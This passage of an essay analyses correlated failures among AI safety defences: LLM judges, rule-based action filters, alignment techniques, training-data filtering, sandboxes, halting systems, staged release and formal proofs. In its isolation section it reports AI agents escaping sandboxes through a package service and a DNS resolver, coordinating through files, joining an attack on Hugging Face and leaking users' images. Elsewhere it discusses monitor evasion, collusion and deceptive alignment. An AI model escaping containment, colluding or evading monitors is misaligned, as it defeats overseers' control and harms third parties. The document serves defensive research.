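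Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, running various models, produced 48 programs in three programming languages that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Using different languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, in 81 the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

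Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two good programs can outvote a bad one. Without that program, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. Voting did little about the mistake that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

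### The beta factor

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as a design flaw or a maintenance error, disables several components at once. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If each of two components fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

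βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two backup pumps each fail to start 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), both will fail about once in 930 attempts. Nearly all of these double failures come from the common cause, so making the pumps' separate faults rarer would hardly help.

For the two monitors above, a β of 0.59 gives the correct figure of 8.3 percent. For larger groups, the model overestimates the chance that all the monitors fail, because each has a one-in-ten chance of catching an attack even when the claim is false. With ten monitors, it gives 8.0 percent, but the true figure is 3.5 percent. More elaborate models estimate separately how often a common cause disables two components, three components and so on.

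Choosing β is the harder problem for AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from decades of pump records from many plants. Nobody has comparable records of scientific claims about neural networks turning out to be false, and one false claim may affect every monitor in the industry at once. A developer can still use the formula to calculate how large β would have to be before a second defence was no longer worth adding.

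### Language models that check the same actions

Language models from different companies seem to make similar mistakes, though AI developers often use several as judges on the assumption that their mistakes differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

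Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

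*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) contains the most relevant measurements for AI safety. Yang tested whether five safeguards would stop 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might take, such as deleting a database. Four of the safeguards were language models acting as judges. The fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action and use no model.

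Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 percent did. The rules missed 13.4 percent. Only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. The misses of a judge from another company were about as strongly correlated with the other judges' misses as those of judges from the same company were with each other.

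In these figures, a safeguard succeeds if it refers an action to a person. Yang also counted referrals as misses, since nobody may be available to review them, and compared what each safeguard would add to every possible set of three judges. On their own, the rules missed slightly more actions than the average judge, 13.9 percent against 13.3. But across the four sets, the rules caught 86 of the actions that all three judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught only 22.

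An extra pack of rules for cloud services then cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, to 11.1 percent. It added nothing to any set of three judges, because every action it newly caught had already been stopped by at least one of the three. Testing the rules alone would have made the pack look like a substantial improvement.

Yang found no clear correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but did not establish that they are independent. On another research team's shell commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rules and judges were about halfway between failing independently and always failing together. On cloud services and other subjects that the original rules did not target, the rules by themselves missed 53 percent of cases. The study also did not test an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that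 none of them matches.

A developer therefore needs to know both how often each defence fails and how much its failures overlap with those of the others, because these are separate properties. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents them separately when choosing models to combine. Each model has a hidden score and errs when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold determines how often the model errs, and the correlation between scores determines how often two models err together.

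### Seven alignment techniques compared

Yang's safeguards all examine finished proposals for action. Dung and Mai considered techniques for making an AI system safe in the first place, and asked which of them would fail in the same conditions. They chose seven techniques and seven general failure modes, by which they mean conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, for example because it makes their systems less capable.
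- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the checks on them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general.
- **Checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
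- **Generalization:** a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

Each of the 49 cells in the paper's table is filled in by argument, drawing on published research. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is marked as not vulnerable to collusion because the feedback comes from people, so there is no second AI system to collude with. It is marked as vulnerable to extreme capability because people can't rate work they don't understand. The table here lists the results for each technique.

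| Technique | How it is meant to work | Fails under | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the preferred ones | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalization | |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model rates answers using written principles | The same five, and collusion | |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion | |
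| AI debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalization | Cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts in a model's activations | Deception, generalization | |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | Cost, generalization | |

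The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five failure modes. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer failure modes but cost much more. Debate and representation engineering fall between these two groups in cost, and in the table, they share only one failure mode, dangerous generalization.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the three cheap techniques would be very risky. They recommend that publicly funded projects, which face less competitive pressure than companies, consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification, and they think Scientist AI is the more practical of the two. They want companies to study whether debate can be added to normal training and combined with representation engineering. They also call for more research on generalization, because it is a problem for every technique except Scientist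 AI. They would often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over one that fails less often but in the same conditions.

The two-monitor calculation supports that last recommendation. The table gives weaker support for the others because its entries are judgements, as Dung and Mai acknowledge, and some are debatable. For example, they expect representation engineering to work on models of any ability, but Braun found that steering vectors, one of its main tools, pushed a 7-billion-parameter model the wrong way on some questions.

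The text and table also disagree in places, and the version Dung and Mai published in 2026 repeats the discrepancies. According to the table, deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but the text says it may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two and no longer counts among the techniques with the fewest. The text calls capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it as unclear. At one point the discussion also says that dangerous generalization is not a failure mode of representation engineering, although the table and the detailed analysis both count it as one.

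A shared failure condition matters more the likelier it is and the more it raises each technique's failure rate. Counting shared conditions therefore doesn't measure how correlated the techniques' failures are. Two techniques that share five very unlikely conditions may be safer together than two that share one likely condition.

### Scientific claims as shared causes

None of the seven columns covers the possibility that the science behind a technique is wrong. Dung and Mai write in their introduction, for example, that representation engineering might fail if important behaviours are not linked to stable internal representations. A column for this failure would have made the technique look less robust.

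The next table adds columns for the claims examined in earlier sections and rows for two kinds of monitor, which Dung and Mai did not cover. The entries are inferred from the evidence on each claim, and no study has tested them. "Heavy" means the measure would probably fail if the claim were false.

| Measure | Concepts are directions | Features stay put after training | Small models predict large ones | Behaviour in tests carries over to use | Written reasoning reflects computation |
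|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI feedback | Little | Little | Some | Heavy | Little |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Little | Little | Heavy | Heavy | Little |
| AI debate | Little | Little | Some | Heavy | Little |
| Representation engineering | Heavy | Heavy | Little | Some | Little |
| Scientist AI | Little | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Iterated amplification | Little | Little | Some | Heavy | Little |
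| Linear probe | Heavy | Heavy | Little | Some | Little |
| Monitor that reads reasoning | Little | Little | Little | Some | Heavy |

Training on feedback adjusts weights until the outputs improve, so it doesn't matter how the network stores a concept. But developers judge the result by how the model behaves in training and tests, and they learn little if it behaves differently elsewhere. Weak-to-strong generalization relies heavily on prediction because its main evidence comes from weak models supervising stronger ones today, and developers would have to extrapolate from that to people supervising systems far more able than themselves. The second column assumes that developers keep using the same probe or direction after an update. If they find it again after each update, the rating drops from "heavy" to "some".

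A linear probe and a steering vector depend heavily on the same two assumptions, so a company that used the probe as a backup for the steering vector could lose both defences to a single error. If the error were the assumption that models represent concepts as directions, adding a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would protect the company better, even if that monitor caught fewer attacks in testing.

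Debate and representation engineering don't rely heavily on any of the same assumptions, which is another reason to study them together. Most of the training methods rely heavily on the assumption that behaviour in tests carries over to use, which is close to Dung and Mai's finding on generalization. Combining one training method with another therefore gives a developer little protection if that assumption is wrong.

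### How to measure joint failure

Developers can replace some of these judgements with measurements by running two defences on the same attacks and counting how often both fail. If they fail alone with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail on the same input is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For the two monitors that share a claim, ρ is 0.56 when averaged over the developer's uncertainty. On a model where the claim holds, it is 0.

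Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) warn in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that researchers often confuse three questions. The first is whether two defences fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula describes. The second is whether the same harmful requests can get past both defences when an attacker rewrites the prompt for each one. The third is how often an attacker defeats the whole system with every defence in place. Answering one does not answer the others, and the company that runs the system mainly needs the answer to the third.

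Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for language models against an automated attacker that adapted to each one. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but some requests are easier to get a model to answer. When they ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards, the successes of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. The study did not reliably detect a higher correlation between the failures of any two safeguards. The overlap might therefore come from the requests rather than from any similarity between the safeguards.

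If two monitors fail together because they rely on the same claim, replacing one of them can help. If they fail together because certain requests are hard for any monitor to recognize, the developer may do better to limit what the model can do with those requests. Combining safeguards can also block more harmless requests than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected their full set of safeguards to refuse 60 percent of harmless test prompts, based on the individual results, but it refused 83 percent.

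Independence between very reliable defences is hard to test. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems. If two defences each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss one in a million. To show with 95 percent confidence that the joint rate is no higher, a developer would need to run about three million attacks without both defences missing the same one.

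A shared scientific claim is easier to test, because the developer can break it on purpose. For example, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the model until a frozen probe stops working, as happened by accident in many of Duan's experiments, and then run every defence on the copy. If two monitors both rely on features staying in the same place, and each misses 90 percent of attacks when the features move, 50 attacks would be enough to show that they fail together. Both monitors would miss about 40 of the same attacks on the copy, and probably none of the same attacks on the original model. If a different defence still stopped most of the attacks on the copy, the developer would have direct evidence that it adds protection when features move.

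Fine-tuning makes the claim false in only one way, so the developer should repeat the test with other changes, such as new kinds of attack or a successor model. The results help the developer estimate how often the defences fail together when the claim is false. The developer must still judge how likely the claim is to be false, but can rely on that judgement much less if a defence has survived the test.

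## Measures that need few claims about how networks learn

A developer who wants defences that do not fail together needs some that would work in much the same way whatever scientists discover about neural networks. Five kinds of measure come close to this. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, isolate a model and stop it quickly, or limit what it may do and who may use it. Governments and companies can protect the things a misused model would threaten. For some systems, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that certain harms can't happen. All five still depend on assumptions, but mostly about computer security, biology and organizations, which people have studied for longer than deep learning.

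### Withholding dangerous training data

A developer can remove documents containing dangerous knowledge before training starts, rather than train the model to withhold that knowledge, which fine-tuning may bring back out. The developer then doesn't need to know how the model would have stored the knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. They filtered out harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, such as how laboratories modify viruses, because they could safely test the models' knowledge of these with a public set of questions.

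The filter first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. It kept the roughly 92 percent of pretraining documents that this search did not flag. The researchers then used a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power needed for training, even when the researchers used the classifier throughout.

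| Training data | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, each answer scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25 percent on the biothreat questions. The filtered models beat that when they could compare the answers, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, even though the researchers had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the models could not compare the answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. But the unfiltered model had learned only a modest amount about biothreats, so the filter didn't have much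 to keep out.

The more important test was whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout.

Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards compared with filtering, trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous topics. Its designers want to erase everything the model encodes linearly about those topics, so the method relies on claims about directions in the model's activations and on the changes persisting. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly disabled circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biothreat scores.

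Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking held up in this test, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by giving trusted users a database of the withheld facts.

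Filtering therefore depends on attackers not being able to get good material easily. They need little computing power, since the fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two chips. But good data may be hard to get, because the question set and its papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Filtering also depends on the filter missing very little. The term search found 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. At that rate, a collection with 100,000 relevant documents would still contain about 2,000 after filtering. The experiments don't show how few such documents would be enough for a much larger model to learn the material.

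Filtering also depends on one claim about how networks learn. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. In earlier experiments by other researchers, filtering out toxic text made some models easier to attack.

### Why filtering did less against hacking

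The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at hacking during training, although nobody had tried to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

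The cuts to the model's hacking skills had a small effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so about 48 points of the 57-point improvement remained after the cuts.

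Timing may explain part of the difference from the biology results. K3.1 Pro uses the same pretrained base as K3, so Moonshot made its cuts after the model had been trained on whatever the pretraining data contained about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of pretraining.

The subject probably matters more. A fact about a virus appears in a limited number of papers, but an exploit is a program, and finding a flaw in someone else's code takes much the same skill as finding one in your own. Moonshot would have had to remove much of the programming ability it was selling to get rid of that skill.

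The tests differed too. Moonshot gave the model the software's source code, a short hint, the compiled program and three attempts. This resembles the test in which the filtered biology models were given the abstract, where filtering also failed. Size could also matter, since Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the biology models and may be better at working out what its training data omitted.

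If timing was the main problem, the next developer should filter earlier, but that would achieve little if hacking grows out of general programming skill. The K3 score favours the second explanation. K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks, so most of the gain came with later training, from which Moonshot had removed the security data. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the later training may have taught the model to use security knowledge it had picked up in pretraining.

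Moonshot said that it did not want freely available models to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models. It did not claim that the cuts made the model harmless. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The cuts may therefore have kept Moonshot from adding much to what attackers could already download, though only Moonshot ran the comparison.

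### Isolation and the power to halt

Isolation puts a model in a sandbox, an environment from which it can't reach other systems. Halting stops the model from producing output. Neither requires anyone to know what the model is thinking, or whether it thinks at all. In 2026, OpenAI's research models exposed weaknesses in both.

The first escape came in July, during an internal test of hacking ability. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they could all use an internal service that supplied software packages. They left each other messages in files they wrote to the service, and reached the internet through it. Thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses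 training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI paused training for two weeks and strengthened its sandboxes.

The second escape, on 20 September, led to OpenAI's autumn pause. An agent working on a search task had access to a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. It found that it could use the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert.

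In both cases the agents got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use. A sandbox protects against the escape routes its builders have thought of, and they can easily overlook an ordinary support service.

OpenAI first blocked the DNS route in two independent layers, then took frontier training offline and put three barriers around each job. A sandbox limits the job's permissions, a virtual machine separates it from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. In tests, OpenAI's own models attacked these barriers and found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It is much better for the company to find such weaknesses in its own tests, but the results also show how many weaknesses an experienced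 security team can leave.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the new halting system connects to every research job that runs a model. If the system breaks down, the models stop, which was not true of the old system. Staff notice a breakdown because it interrupts research, so the protection isn't lost without anyone knowing. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

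A halt takes up to 35 seconds because the servers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is working to shorten this, but faster detection would help more. If the system had halted the September run at the 15-minute alert, the agent would have had under 16 minutes outside instead of about two and three quarter hours. An instant halt would have shortened that time by less than 4 percent more. A halt also can't undo anything the model has already sent.

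Isolation works only if the model cannot find a way out, which is an assumption about the model's ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. As models improve, it therefore becomes less safe to assume that a system is secure enough to contain them.

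Isolation also protects people mainly while the model is of little use to them. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start to use a model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and from then on relies more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's training. Those measures require more claims about how networks learn than isolation does.

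### Limited permissions and reversible release

A model that can't be kept isolated can still have limited permissions. An assistant that answers questions about a company's accounts might be able to read them but not make payments, and a coding agent might propose changes to a program but need an engineer to deploy them. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model tries to get round them, unless the software has a flaw the model can exploit.

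The main difficulty is choosing the permissions. Two permissions that are harmless separately, such as writing a file and fetching a package, can be dangerous together, as the July and September escapes show. Human approval can fail because people may stop reading closely when almost every action is fine. If an engineer reviews 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful one will appear about every 50 working days, after thousands that were fine. OpenAI generally requires its staff to use Auto-Review, a tool that checks its coding agent's actions and sends risky ones back to the user. This leaves people with fewer decisions, but it relies on the tool to find the risky actions.

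Staged release limits how much harm a mistake can do before the developer discovers it. Suppose a developer releases a model to 1,000 users for a week, then to 100,000, and then to 10 million. If a flaw gives dangerous help to one user in 500 each week, the developer will probably discover it in the first stage, after about two cases. Releasing the model to all 10 million users at once would lead to about 20,000 cases in the first week.

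A staged release is less likely to catch rare failures early. If the flaw affects one user in a million each week, the first stage has about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it and the second about 10 percent, so the developer will probably find it only after full release, when it causes ten cases a week. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. A patient attacker can wait until the model is available to everybody, and the people a company invites to try a model early are unlikely to include many criminals.

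A developer can also keep some abilities permanently at an early stage of release. OpenAI offers its strongest help with cyberdefence and the life sciences only to experts it has vetted, in programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind. Because the company decides beforehand whom to trust, the model doesn't have to infer from a conversation whether someone defends hospitals or attacks them. This approach depends instead on good vetting and on nobody stealing an expert's account.

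All of this is worth much less if the developer can't go back a stage, and publishing weights is the clearest example of a step it can't undo. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. That left at most 12 days when it could still withdraw the model in response to a newly discovered danger.

Some effects of releasing a model can't be reversed even if the developer keeps the weights private. A user who has obtained a working exploit still has it after the company closes their account. Competitors can train a model on another model's answers, and that copy remains after the original is gone. OpenAI looks for this among its users. During the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, its agents also leaked ChatGPT users' private images to the internet. A developer planning a staged release therefore needs to ask at each stage what it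 could still reverse, and should expect to be able to reverse less as the release proceeds.

### Protection outside the model

Some measures protect whatever a model might help someone attack, rather than changing the model. They work against harm from any source, including people who don't use AI. In 2018, Canadian virologists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA, at a time when no language model could have helped them.

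Screening DNA orders is a response to that kind of risk. The supplier compares each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. The screening applies whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or their own research, because anyone who can't make DNA themselves has to order it.

Screening has worked badly where DNA suppliers applied it loosely. In a 2024 test, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them delivered. Even good screening protects little if some suppliers skip it. If nine suppliers in ten refused a dangerous order, an attacker who tried ten at random would have about a 65 percent chance of getting it filled. A rule that required suppliers to report refused orders to each other would make later attempts much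 harder.

Screening also depends on a scientific claim, in this case the biological claim that dangerous sequences look like known dangerous sequences. AI has begun to weaken that claim. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used protein-design software to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, working only on computers, and found that many got past screening tools. The tools' makers then updated them, and the updated tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The claim had failed in part, but researchers found out first, and the makers could repair the tools without knowing how the design software represented proteins.

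Fixing software flaws has a similar advantage, because neither people nor AI systems can exploit a flaw that has been fixed. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disabled computers in British hospitals and many other organizations by using a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The fix blocked that route, and the victims were largely organizations that had not installed it.

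Patching works only if defenders install repairs before attackers exploit the flaw, and they have less and less time to do so. When a company publishes a repair, it also reveals where the flaw was. Moonshot's hacking test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, and the released model could exploit four out of five. A hospital that takes two months to install updates was already at risk in 2017 and is at greater risk now. But the same models can also help defenders find flaws first. Moonshot argues that open models are especially useful to people who maintain old code that rarely gets a security review.

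Emergency plans are meant for cases where prevention has failed. Hospitals can keep protective equipment and practise working without computers, governments can prepare to produce vaccines quickly, and companies can store backups where an intruder can't alter them. A ship waiting near Rongelap during the Castle Bravo test would have shortened the islanders' exposure whether the forecast was wrong about the yield, the wind or the stratosphere. Such plans can work without an explanation of the failure, but they require enough time to respond and enough survivors and working equipment to carry them out. They therefore do little against a harm that is sudden, worldwide and permanent.

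### Mathematical proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with proofs of safety, which can cover every situation a system might face, while testing covers only some. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

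For a program that controls the gates of a dam, the world model might include how fast the gates open and a maximum inflow of 500 cubic metres per second, and the specification might require the water level to stay below 100 metres. A proof could then cover every possible sequence of inflows up to the maximum, far more than anyone could test.

But the proof can be correct and still leave people in danger. A storm might bring 700 cubic metres per second, which the proof doesn't cover. The program might also satisfy the specification by releasing so much water that it floods a town downstream, because nobody included the town in the specification.

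Let A now be the claim that the world model and the specification are both right, and suppose the proof limits the chance of harm in that case to δ. The overall chance of harm then satisfies

P(F) ≤ δ + P(not-A)

If δ is one in a million and there is a 1 percent chance that the model or specification leaves out something important, the guarantee is only that the risk is below about 1 percent. Improving the proof until δ is one in a billion would barely change that figure.

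Relying on a proof removes the need for most claims about neural networks. A small, simple program can check each step, and the check is equally reliable whether a mathematician or an untrustworthy AI system wrote the proof. A developer could let a model that nobody understands write a control program and a proof that the program behaves as required, then run the program only if the proof passes the check. Proving things about the model itself is much harder. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons.

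The best precedent is in ordinary software. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, work correctly. It covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, so few companies could afford to verify a program of ordinary size this way.

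AI is making proofs easier to produce. Two months after Dalrymple and colleagues published their proposal, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs that a computer could check. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November 2026, OpenAI was illustrating the scale of its research by citing the 10,000 agents it had organized to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The British research agency ARIA has also funded the field through a £59 million programme launched under Dalrymple.

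The main criticism of proofs applies even if they become easier to produce. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world, and that the worst dangers involve things too complicated to model precisely. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for example, one would need an accurate model of the human body and of how bodies differ. Such a model requires measurements that nobody has made, and greater mathematical ability can't supply them.

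Dalrymple and colleagues treat the quality of each of the three parts as a matter of degree and allow the world model to include uncertainty, so it need not be perfect. Including uncertainty helps where engineers know roughly how uncertain they are, as with the inflow to a dam, but helps much less where the danger is something they left out of the model. Dickson's criticism is therefore strongest for biology and human behaviour and weakest for software, where the "world" is a computer that people designed. Proofs about software could remove whole classes of the flaws that AI models now exploit, including flaws in sandboxes.

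Even there, the specification can be wrong. Suppose OpenAI had proved before September that no agent could open a connection to an outside computer. The proof could have been correct without stopping the agent, because the agent sent its questions to the DNS resolver and the resolver made the connection. To write a specification that ruled this out, someone would still have had to realize that a service for looking up addresses could also carry messages.

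### The assumptions that remain

The table lists what each measure still needs. Its entries for silent failure assume that the developer makes no extra checks.

| Measure | Remaining claim about AI models | Other assumptions | Can it fail silently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A model can't work out the missing knowledge from the rest | The filter misses little, and attackers can't supply the material | Yes, especially after the weights are public |
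| Isolation | The model can't find a way out | Builders have covered every route, including support services | Yes, if the monitor misses the escape too |
| Power to halt | The model can't disable the system or act elsewhere | Somebody or something detects the problem in time | Yes, until someone needs it, unless a breakdown stops the model |
| Limited permissions | The model can't exploit the software that enforces them | Permitted actions are harmless in combination, and people read what they approve | Yes |
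| Staged release | Behaviour at one stage resembles behaviour at the next | Early users resemble later ones, and the developer can still go back | Yes, for rare harms |
| DNA screening | AI can't easily design dangerous sequences that look harmless | Nearly all suppliers screen, and attackers have to order from them | Yes, the order looks normal |
| Software patching | Attackers' models don't find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them | Organizations install the repairs | Yes, until an attack |
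| Emergency planning | AI doesn't cause harm too fast or too widely for a response | Supplies, staff and backups survive | Partly, since drills reveal some gaps |
| Mathematical proof | For a proof about a whole AI system, the world model covers everything the system can do that matters | The specification is complete, and the hardware and proof checker work | Yes, the proof stays valid |

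## How much to spend on protection against scientific error

Measures that rely on few claims about neural networks take money and staff time, and they can make a model slower or less useful. If current science is right, many of them also protect less well than measures built on it. A developer therefore has to decide how much to give up for protection that matters mainly if the science is wrong.

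### When a mistake is likelier than the disaster

One influential argument for spending on this protection comes from the study of catastrophes that experts consider almost impossible. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagined a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only P(F|A), the chance of the catastrophe (F) if the report's argument is sound (A). The overall chance also includes P(F|not-A) P(not-A), the chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed and, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. This adds one in a million to the overall chance, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance that a safety measure fails likewise includes the case where the science behind it is wrong.

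The conclusion depends on two premises. The first is that experts make serious mistakes in far more than one in a billion arguments. The second is that when they do, catastrophe is much more likely than they calculated. There is good evidence for the first. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher.

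A long argument is more likely to contain an error. In one safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, the estimated chance of the collider destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

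The premise about what follows from a mistake is weaker, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence, because nobody would be left to observe a history in which the Earth had been destroyed. But after correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the earlier limit.

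Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. For the Large Hadron Collider, they worked out how low that probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the added risk from errors could be at most about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had given the argument needed to justify such a low figure, though a critic can fairly reply that a high figure needs an argument too.

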